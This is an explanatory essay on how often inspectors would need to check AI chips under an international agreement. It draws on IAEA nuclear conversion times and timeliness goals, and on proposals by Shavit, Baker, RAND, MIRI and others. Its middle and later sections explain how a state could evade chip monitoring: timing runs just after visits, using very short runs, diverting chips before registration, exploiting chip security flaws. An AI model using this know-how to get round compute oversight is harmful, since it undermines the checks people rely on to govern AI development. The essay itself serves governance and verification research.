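# How fast diverted AI chips become dangerous, and how often inspectors would have to look

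## How the IAEA turns conversion time into an inspection schedule

Governments and researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of these proposals rely on controlling computer chips. Developers train and run advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors could count those chips, monitor their use and notice when some go missing. How soon they would have to notice depends on how long a state would need to produce something dangerous with the missing chips. An annual visit may be enough if that takes a year, but scheduled visits would not help if it takes an afternoon. Estimates range from months to close to zero, and some people in the debate doubt that this interval is the right thing to measure.

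The idea of deriving an inspection schedule from such an interval comes from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, uses conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Shorter conversion times call for more frequent inspections. The AI equivalent, compute conversion time, runs from the moment chips leave control until a prohibited AI capability is ready for use. It has no agreed value, and people dispute which steps it should include, so the details of the nuclear version matter, including where that version is less precise than it looks.

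### An objective without numbers

The legal starting point is paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that sets out what a state must accept when it signs an agreement on safeguards (the IAEA's word for its verification work) under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2001 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2002) quotes the objective as the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use, whether into weapons or "for purposes unknown". Diversion means removing material from declared, permitted use. The objective also includes deterrence, since a state that expects early discovery may not try. Because unknown purposes are covered, inspectors don't have to prove that a bomb programme exists, only that material has left peaceful use without explanation.

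INFCIRC/153 gives no figures for how much material is significant or how fast detection must be to count as timely. The IAEA gave the job of setting them to a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which worked on it for several years. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI identified four terms that needed a number: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they had gone, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. They were never requirements, but the IAEA has kept them in its glossaries.

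Two of the four, detection probability and false alarm rate, are statistical. In the IAEA's 2001 glossary, a "high" detection probability is 90% and a "low" one is 20%, and the false alarm rate is usually 5% or less. Even a timely inspection therefore has only some chance of detecting a diversion. Proposals for AI chips would have to reproduce the other two, quantity and time.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20% of the uranium. The IAEA calls these direct-use materials because a weapon maker can use them without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium is an indirect-use material, and its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.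 All these figures allow for processing losses, so they are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction).

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, thinks the direct-use figures are far too high. His organisation estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon takes about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium with low technical skill and 3 kg with high skill, and it has proposed cutting the significant quantities by a factor of about eight. The IAEA (2022) kept the old values in its glossary. Cochran points out that much smaller quantities could also change the estimated conversion times. Setting an inspection interval for chips likewise requires first setting the amount diverted, because a smaller stock takes longer to do the same computation.

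### What the conversion times include

The conversion times in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries are identical. The middle column below lists the main work needed to turn each material into a finished metal component.

| Starting material | Work still to do | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | Cast and machine the parts | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium dioxide; unirradiated mixtures; scrap | Reduce to metal, then shape | 1–3 weeks |
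| The same elements inside irradiated reactor fuel | Separate chemically from the fuel, reduce to metal, shape | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | Enrich the uranium, or irradiate uranium or thorium and separate the product; then as above | 3–12 months |

Within the second row, pure compounds tend towards one week, and mixtures and scrap towards three.

These estimates are for a state that has everything ready except the nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that all the conversion and manufacturing facilities exist, that the state has tested its processes (for instance by making dummy components out of a substitute material), and that it has built, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA also assumed that the state had planned a sequence of actions that would probably succeed, with little risk of discovery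 before it had at least one device.

The IAEA's estimate of conversion time leaves out the time needed to transport diverted material to the conversion site. It also stops at finished metal components, so it excludes assembling the weapon and any later steps, such as mounting it on a missile. Conversion time is therefore shorter than the time from theft to usable bomb, by an amount the IAEA does not estimate.

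Cochran checked the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days for metal against the Hiroshima bomb. By his estimate, Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than went into the weapon, so the last of the uranium needed could hardly have left much before that date. Shipping it to Los Alamos took about two days. The last finished components left New Mexico by air on the morning of 26 July. Los Alamos must therefore have made them in nine days or less, though no one had made such components for an actual weapon before. The case fits the IAEA's assumptions well because the non-nuclear parts were ready. It is a single case, reconstructed from production and shipping dates, but it suggests that the IAEA's shortest conversion time is realistic.

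Cochran is less satisfied with the other rows. Three weeks for compounds seems too long to him, since a small shielded laboratory could turn a few significant quantities of plutonium into metal within days. For irradiated fuel, the time depends largely on what the state already has. He cites an Oak Ridge study of a "quick and dirty" reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. A state could have one running four to six months after starting construction and produce the first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A Sandia National Laboratories study put the lead time at about eight months with a staff of six technicians. The IAEA assumes the plant already exists, so its 1–3 months doesn't include either period. The fuel may also need time to cool. Power reactor fuel normally cools for 180 days or more before reprocessing, although the Manhattan Project waited only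 32 to 50 days for its more lightly irradiated fuel.

Under the assumption about facilities, irradiated fuel is at most three months from a bomb component, but without that assumption it may be most of a year away. The IAEA makes the assumption out of caution. It designed its standard inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria, on the premise that it could not rule out the necessary capabilities in any state, whatever else it knew about that state. Anyone who estimates a compute conversion time must likewise decide whether to assume that data centres, power supplies and skilled staff are already in place.

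### From conversion time to a calendar of visits

The IAEA uses two further quantities to turn conversion time into an inspection schedule. The first is detection time, which the agency's 2001 glossary defines as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Under the assumptions about a well-prepared state, detection time should roughly equal conversion time, because if inspectors discover the loss before the state has finished the components, other governments can still try to stop it.

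A separate detection time for every chemical form in every building would be hard to administer, so the IAEA works with three target values, the timeliness detection goals:

- one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium metal or plutonium dioxide
- three months for irradiated direct-use material, mainly plutonium in spent fuel
- one year for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium

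The second and third goals equal the upper limits of their conversion-time ranges (1–3 months and 3–12 months). The first goal, one month, is longer than the three weeks needed for the slowest compounds and at least three times the 7–10 days needed for metal. By the IAEA's estimate, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish making components about three weeks before the next one. Cochran calls this gap puzzling and does not explain it. His larger objection is that both the conversion time and the goal leave too little time for diplomacy, an objection that recurs in the debate about chips.

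To turn its goals into visits, the IAEA distinguishes between two kinds of diversion and uses different checks against each. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity within a short time, perhaps in one action. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts over months until they add up to a significant quantity.

Against protracted diversion it relies on bookkeeping. The operator of a facility periodically takes a complete physical inventory, and the time between two such inventories is the material balance period. FDD (2017), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, puts it at a year in the majority of cases. IAEA inspectors verify the inventory and compare it with the books by means of a simple equation:

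MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the inventory at the beginning of the period (PB) plus everything that came in (X), minus everything that went out (Y) and the inventory at the end (PE). Where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Where it is liquid or powder, measurement error makes some difference inevitable and can conceal theft. Cochran gives the example of a pilot reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1%, or 800 kg, is plutonium. The accounts of such plants are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of throughput, which here is 4–8 kg of plutonium, or between half a significant quantity and a whole one. He estimates that in a plant ten times as large, a state could take a significant quantity undetected in about a month. His figures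 agree with the IAEA's 2022 glossary, where the expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspectorate for chips would not have this measurement problem.

The annual inventory is no use against a state that takes all the material at once in February and has weapon components by March. To detect this kind of abrupt diversion, the IAEA adds interim inventory verifications, which are visits within the material balance period to confirm that the declared material is still there. The timeliness goals determine how far apart these visits are. Taken at face value, a one-month goal means twelve checks a year. The annual inventory can count as one of them, which leaves eleven interim visits. A three-month goal leaves three interim visits. For indirect-use material, the annual inventory is enough by itself.

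Actual inspection schedules are looser than this arithmetic implies, for several reasons. One is that INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow, and caps them. A facility with no more than 5 "effective kilograms" gets at most one routine inspection a year. (For plutonium, an effective kilogram is a kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so less enriched uranium counts for much less.) For larger facilities that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is 30 × √L person-days a year or 450, whichever is greater, where L is the larger of the inventory and annual throughput in effective kilograms. A plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year could receive up to about 950 person-days of inspection. The limit for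 a reactor or sealed store is 50 person-days a year.

Cochran reports that limited resources and resistance from member states keep actual inspection frequencies below the goals. According to FDD, the IAEA's annual self-evaluation gives more weight to whether a significant quantity has gone missing over the whole period than to timeliness. The IAEA also has some freedom to vary how much notice it gives and when it inspects, including by inspecting at random, which changes what a given number of visits can achieve.

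### From the material to the state

Conversion time as described so far depends only on the material, so eight kilograms of plutonium metal has a conversion time of 7–10 days in every country. Since the 1990s the IAEA has moved away from basing schedules on the material alone, after inspectors found undeclared nuclear material and activities in states that had accepted full safeguards. A schedule built around declared stocks could do little to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and then with inspection plans for individual states.

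Under the 2001 glossary, longer goals may already apply to a state if the IAEA has concluded, and continues to conclude, that it has no undeclared material or activities. The three goals apply in full to states without an additional protocol and to states for which the IAEA has not reached that conclusion. The reason for the difference is the assumption about facilities. If the IAEA has good grounds for believing that a state has no secret conversion plant, that state would need longer to convert the material than the table allows.

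By the 2022 edition, the definition itself reflected this change. The IAEA now describes detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step in an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In the glossary's example, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and converts the product to plutonium metal at a secret location. Inspectors can try to detect any of these steps. Analysts draw up the paths based on what is technically plausible for the state, given its nuclear industry and capabilities, without considering its intentions. For each state, the IAEA then sets performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period, and chooses the kind and frequency of inspections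 to meet them.

The 2001 edition has an entry for the three goals in its chapter on safeguards concepts. The corresponding chapter of the 2022 edition has no such entry, although it keeps the conversion-time table with the same values. The phrase "timeliness detection goals" still appears in the entry on inspection frequency, but without numbers. The IAEA still uses conversion time to determine how timely detection must be under the Safeguards Criteria, which remain the main basis for inspections in states that have no individual plan, so the missing entry does not mean the IAEA has dropped the goals. The safer reading is that one month, three months and one year are the well-documented values of the older system, and that the current one allows the interval to differ from state to state.

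An inspection schedule for AI chips could therefore follow either of two IAEA models. Under the older model, the schedule would be based on how fast a given stock of chips could yield a prohibited capability if everything else were ready, and the same estimate would apply to every state. The newer model would treat the chips as one step on a path to that capability, so the time available would depend on what else the state has.

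### The AI terms that take the place of plutonium

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Its computing power is usually measured against that of the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip that works three times as fast counts as three. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with each other.

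A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. People measure the size of a computation by its total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second; an H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work. No real computation keeps a chip at its peak all the time, and the share that it does achieve is the utilisation. Together these give the basic relation between chips and time:

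time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The chips are used to produce a model, which consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. Post-training trains the existing model further, for instance to follow instructions or to program better, and usually takes far less computation than training from scratch.

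A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes 6 FLOP per weight for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. An illustrative model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 17 days, and 1,000 would need almost six months.

Running the finished model takes much less computation than training it. It costs about 2 FLOP per weight for each token that the model reads or writes, and the main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. At two bytes per weight, the example model's weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s with 80 gigabytes each, though a practical set-up would use more. Larger models need more chips, but running them still takes far less computation than training them. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Anyone who already has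 them, because the developer published them (an open-weight model) or because somebody stole them, can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model.

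## The view that diverted chips take months to become dangerous

The case for periodic inspection starts with the size of the training runs behind the most capable models, which use thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. A state training such a model in breach of an agreement would need about as much computation. Throughout the run, its chips would either be missing from their declared locations or be doing work the state could not account for. Inspectors who visited once a month would have several chances to notice, and would only need to succeed once before the run ended. On this view, AI chips resemble plutonium in spent fuel, which the IAEA aims to check every three months.

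This view comes from research on designing inspections for large training runs. That research includes no estimate of compute conversion time, and the figure of months comes from the length of the runs.

### A scheme for catching large training runs

The most detailed design comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, an AI company, presented in 2022). It covers training runs above a threshold, H, measured in total FLOP, on specialised data-centre chips, but not on gaming computers or other consumer hardware. The rule could ban such runs, require approval for them, or limit what the resulting model can do. Shavit assumes an opponent who will cheat only if they can still appear to comply, and who may have the help of a government's hackers.

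The scheme begins with a directory that lists the owner of every chip. Governments could compile one because few plants worldwide can make these chips with the necessary precision (fewer than two dozen in 2023). Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to its owner and update its entry when someone resold it.

Each chip then keeps a log. At random moments, its firmware (the control software built into it) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code computed from the copy that no other set of weights would produce. The moments have to be random because an owner who could predict them could swap in harmless weights first.

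Owners must also keep a transcript of each training run, which consists of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. They give inspectors hashes of these records, so the contents stay confidential.

Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random and examine them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. They also rerun short segments of the training on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, to see whether the transcript leads to the logged weights. If it does, they know what the chip was doing and can apply the rule. If the owner can't produce the chip or the transcript, that is itself a sign of guilt.

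Parts of this remain unsolved. Shavit knows of no provably secure way to detect a forged transcript, and other researchers have defeated earlier methods. Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

### How many chips, and how often

The number of chips to examine follows from a sampling formula. Let C be the number of chips the state owns, a the FLOP each can do in a day, T the length of the forbidden run in days, m the number of days between rounds of inspection, f the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day, and p the desired probability of detection. The number of chips to sample in each round is then

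s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (m ÷ T), where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × m))

Here q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip reveals the run. It equals the share of the state's chips that the run uses, multiplied by the chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot.

Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s and the threshold is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Shavit's projection for a Chinchilla-style model with 280 billion weights. Reaching the threshold takes 115,000 H100-days at full speed, so a 30-day run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the stock. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used for all 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run. Each sampled chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and sampling 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of detecting it.

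Spreading the work over a year hardly helps the violator. The run then needs only about 315 chips, so each inspection round is less likely to sample one of them, but there are twelve monthly rounds instead of one. Shavit calculates that even a run a hundred times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't hide the run either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same. The chance of detection depends instead on the size of the forbidden run relative to the state's stock. The table gives his figures for the number of chips to examine each year, with monthly rounds and a 90% chance of detection.

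| Run to be caught | FLOP | H100-days at full speed | Chips a year, stock of 100,000 | Chips a year, stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 6,670 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1,470,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

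These figures assume 100% utilisation, so a real run would take more chip time and be easier to catch. Shavit estimates that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere on earth would take 232,000 chip examinations a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

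The guarantee has two limits that bear on timing. First, it applies only to runs of at least 2H, because a snapshot from before the threshold can't show that the run went on to cross it. Shavit thinks this matters little, since models improve slowly with extra computation and a run of less than twice the threshold may have limited consequences. By the same reasoning, a state that inspectors interrupt halfway through a run may be left with a model nearly as useful as the one it wanted.

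The other limit is that inspectors may not catch the run until m days after it ends, or a month with monthly rounds. The IAEA, by contrast, wants to discover a diversion before the weapon components are finished. Shavit suggests catching violators earlier by setting the threshold at a fraction of H and sampling continuously, but by his formula, halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of chips to examine. Shortening the rounds also adds examinations. A chip that has worked on a run for only a week has an even chance of holding a snapshot, so weekly rounds need nearly twice as many examinations a year as monthly ones, unless chips log more often. More frequent logging slows training, because the other chips in the run may have to wait while one pauses to log.

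### Finding chips that have gone missing

The logs are meant to expose chips that stay in place and do forbidden work. Detecting chips that have been removed takes a simpler check, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would choose a random sample of the serial numbers a data centre has reported, and the operator would have to show them those chips. A treaty could require operators to keep every chip for a minimum period after delivery, so that they could not claim a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere. Cameras in data centres and on transport routes would add a second check. Baker proposes inspecting at random times and on short notice, so that a state could not hide evidence beforehand.

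He argues that states must catch defectors "quickly and reliably". Otherwise, each party has less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat first in case the others do, and is less likely to be stopped once it starts. He also reports the criticism that enrichment technology has become much faster since the IAEA set its timeliness goals. An inspection interval for chips would be open to the same criticism if training sped up after the treaty was signed.

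The nuclear record gives this approach some support. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. Inspections may have deterred such attempts. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued weapons through secret facilities instead. The record is weak evidence that the inspection intervals were short enough, because no state tested them.

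Baker's estimate of how many chips inspectors would have to examine corresponds to one round of sampling a year. He assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. He notes that Google's PaLM took about 6,000 chips for two months, so the assumed violation uses at least ten times as much chip time. He deliberately uses a very high figure for the world's stock, 2.5 billion chips, and finds that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of detection. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories. Finding the same number of missing chips within a month would take twelve rounds a year and twelve times as many examinations.

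### Large scale, years of preparation and four months' notice

Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. That covers developing frontier models and deploying them to large numbers of users. They chose this limit partly to spare smaller users from intrusive inspections, and it doesn't imply that smaller or shorter uses are harmless. They also left open which technical limits would reduce the risks.

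Within that scope, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside (taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start on the last three with relatively little preparation, but could probably get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Finding hidden data centres, or large collections of chips scattered over many places, is a separate task from accounting for the known ones. Inspectors have to do both once a state has moved chips out of a declared data centre.

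Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate how soon inspections could begin, but not how often they would have to happen. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. In one design, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly checked data centre that could analyse confidential records without revealing them. They rate agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies, where speed matters most, as "maybe" verifiable even after five years.

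Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also arrives at a figure in months, for the notice a member should have to give to withdraw lawfully from a treaty that caps the computation used for training. He imagines a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four, so he recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short by diplomatic custom, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

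Finke's figure covers only construction, so a state with chips but no building would also need time for training. A state that diverts chips into a data centre it already has faces no construction delay, and the IAEA's practice of assuming that all facilities exist would exclude construction time from the calculation for every state. Finke also warns that build times could shorten, particularly for sites only just large enough to fall under the cap.

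### What has to be true for months to be right

An interval of months works only if the violator has to train a new model. Shavit acknowledges that people can do substantial harm by further training an existing large model, which may take few chips. He also acknowledges that once a forbidden model exists, its weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. He treats the spread of finished models as outside his scheme, which is meant to control whether anyone creates the most dangerous ones.

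This view also assumes that the violator needs large-scale computation. Shavit reports intense disagreement among researchers about how long the most capable models will depend on it, and notes that a narrow capability often takes far less computation than a general one. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given capability, so inspectors would have to lower H and sample more chips. The hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips sold before 2023 leave another gap, because many lack the necessary security features and governments may be unable to find them. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss. They still expect verification to be workable, which supports the feasibility of inspection but gives no reason to expect the interval to stay at months.

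Lastly, the view assumes that a violator can't finish much faster than today's developers, and this is its least defended assumption. Shavit's proof that extra chips don't help a violator covers whether inspectors find the run, but not whether they find it before it ends. The earlier example had 100,000 H100s, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 63 chips checked every 30 days. Suppose the state removes the chips it uses, so that an empty slot is enough to expose it. With about 960 chips at full speed, the run takes 120 days and spans four checks, and inspectors have a 91% chance of discovering it before it ends. With 3,800 chips, it takes 30 days and spans one check, and the chance is about the same.

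With 11,500 chips, the run takes ten days. A check during those days would almost certainly reveal the gap, but there is only a one-in-three chance that one takes place, and no chance if the state knows the schedule and starts the day after a visit. Random timing, as Baker proposes, would prevent the state from planning around visits, but only more frequent visits would raise the odds above roughly one in three.

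## The view that no inspection schedule is fast enough

The ten-day run in that example would take only about 28 hours if the state used all 100,000 of its H100s at full speed. One randomly timed visit a week would have roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within the run. Daily visits would catch it, in the worst case with less than four hours left, but inspectors who come every day might as well be stationed there permanently. A state that already has the weights of a dangerous model doesn't need to train one.

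On this view, better scheduling can't solve the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously, or states would have to stop keeping them at unmonitored sites. The most detailed proposal for AI would require both. Cochran applied the same reasoning to plutonium and highly enriched uranium in 2005.

### The nuclear precedent

Cochran concluded from the Hiroshima bomb that the IAEA's 7–10 days for metal is realistic, but that bomb took more work to make than the one the IAEA has in mind. It was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and it needed more than one significant quantity. The last shipment alone contained six finished components. A single significant quantity implies an implosion weapon, in which explosives compress the material, and a state would have to cast and machine only one or two components.

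Cochran finds the one-month goal both too long to catch a state before it finishes and too short for diplomacy. He thinks there is too little time even for IAEA staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to then report to the United Nations Security Council. More frequent visits would fix only the first problem, because even if inspectors discovered the theft of plutonium metal within an hour, governments would have at most ten days to respond.

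Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, either as metal or in compounds. A state with its own reprocessing plant can divert already separated plutonium, so the time allowed falls from the 1–3 months for spent fuel to the weeks for compounds. He would therefore forbid non-weapon states to have reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. He would also forbid smaller-scale research on reprocessing, which trains specialists and provides shielded laboratories.

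The same argument applies to enrichment plants. A state can reconfigure a centrifuge plant to make weapon-grade uranium, and can easily hide a small one. Starting from fresh reactor fuel instead of natural uranium can cut the enrichment work by more than 80%. Cochran calculates that a state using centrifuges from the European company Urenco might then need only 22 machines, instead of 136, to produce one significant quantity a year. His rules would let non-weapon states have reactors but not enrich or recycle their own fuel.

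One of three replies the IAEA's documents suggest is that the timeliness goals were never binding. That means the agency didn't break a rule, but the goals could still be too loose.

Deterrence is a better reply. A state that finishes its components in ten days still risks being discovered within the month and then sanctioned or attacked, perhaps when it has only one bomb. Inspections may therefore prevent a diversion that they would have been too slow to interrupt. But INFCIRC/153 refers to the risk of *early* detection, and late detection deters only a state that expects to end up worse off even with the weapon.

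The remaining reply is that the IAEA can't impose the remedy, which is to abolish enrichment and reprocessing. INFCIRC/153 requires it to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development and interfering unduly in its peaceful nuclear work. Governments would have to strike a new bargain, and some of them, such as Japan's, would have to give up plants they already had. This is a serious political obstacle, but it doesn't answer Cochran's point about timing.

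### Continuous monitoring of AI chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the AI version as a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above a fixed size and restricted research that could make smaller runs just as dangerous. They believe a single superintelligence, whoever built it, could cause human extinction, so the chance that late discovery would deter violators counts for little in their argument.

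The treaty would first give each state 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in facilities it had declared to the coalition's technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction. A cluster above the threshold outside a declared facility would be a violation whatever its use, so inspectors wouldn't have to show that anyone had trained a model on it.

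Inside the facilities, monitoring would be continuous. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables make training impractical but still allow finished models to run. If the technical body judged that the available methods couldn't rule out prohibited use, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

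Nuclear inspectors already do some of this. Scher and colleagues cite an IAEA count of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The IAEA uses these to supplement its visits, but the draft treaty has no interval between visits.

Scher and colleagues ask for continuous monitoring because current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners get round remote monitoring, not because of an estimate of compute conversion time. Their calculations also support the view that visits would be too slow. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the treaty's limit on training in 1.2 days, and one with 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. They deliberately set the limit below the size at which they expected danger from the algorithms of 2025, so a state might take much longer to train a dangerous model than to break the rule.

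Chips that never enter the monitoring system are a separate problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) worries that the United States and China might each divert some chips to secret projects before monitoring began. He expects inspectors to find large data centres but is unsure about small ones. The paper estimates that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Cameras in declared facilities would not record such chips going missing, so the coalition would depend on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites to find them.

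### Breakout time and the case for destroying chips

Even perfect monitoring leaves the chips in the country. A government could expel the inspectors and start training openly, and other states would know at once but be unable to stop it. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan. They write that as long as AI chips exist, breakout time (the time from a state's decision to violate the agreement until it has the prohibited capability) may be too short for others to intervene. If states instead dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would be equivalent to extending Cochran's ban on possession to every state.

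They think it is feasible to track chips and verify their use, so they doubt that a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips" and don't recommend doing so. Keeping the chips lets people continue to use existing AI models safely. It also gives states a reason to join the coalition, which would let members keep using and making chips under supervision but deny them to outsiders. They present this as a compromise between political viability and effectiveness, and admit that they may not have struck the best balance. They add that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time only if algorithms did not improve.

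Their confidence that monitoring is enough depends on "political will for enforcement". Monitoring alone doesn't lengthen breakout time, so states would have to be ready to act quickly. The draft treaty allows for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. It also permits limits on annual chip production, so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice (Finke recommends four) and, during that time, hand over its clusters or make them permanently unusable.

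Scher and colleagues mention stronger options for dealing with a state that ignored these terms. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that would disable them unless several governments kept renewing their approval. States could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. Governments would agree on any of these responses in advance and could carry them out much faster than the diplomacy Cochran had in mind. The switches and locks would also give each government power over the others' lawful computing.

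### Chips that block prohibited work

A lock that depends on a government's approval still needs someone to decide to use it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that would enforce agreed rules automatically. Each AI chip would have a small, tamper-protected security processor that could check what the chip was doing. In one version, the processor would only produce evidence that the owner was following the rules. In another, it would block work that broke them, for instance by stopping the owner from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

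Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the participating states, or a large majority of them. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore still have chips that blocked the forbidden run. If it had its own factories, it could start making chips without the mechanism, but that would take time, and others could react. Stolen chips would also be useless for prohibited training until someone defeated the mechanism.

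In his talk, Scher calls such mechanisms "the gold standard" but says current chips are not secure enough against a state that owns them. Scher and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Aarne and others, expect a robust version to take two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or refit old ones. The rules are also hard to write, because the processor would have to distinguish dangerous from harmless computations using technical information alone, and the harm often depends on what somebody later does with the result.

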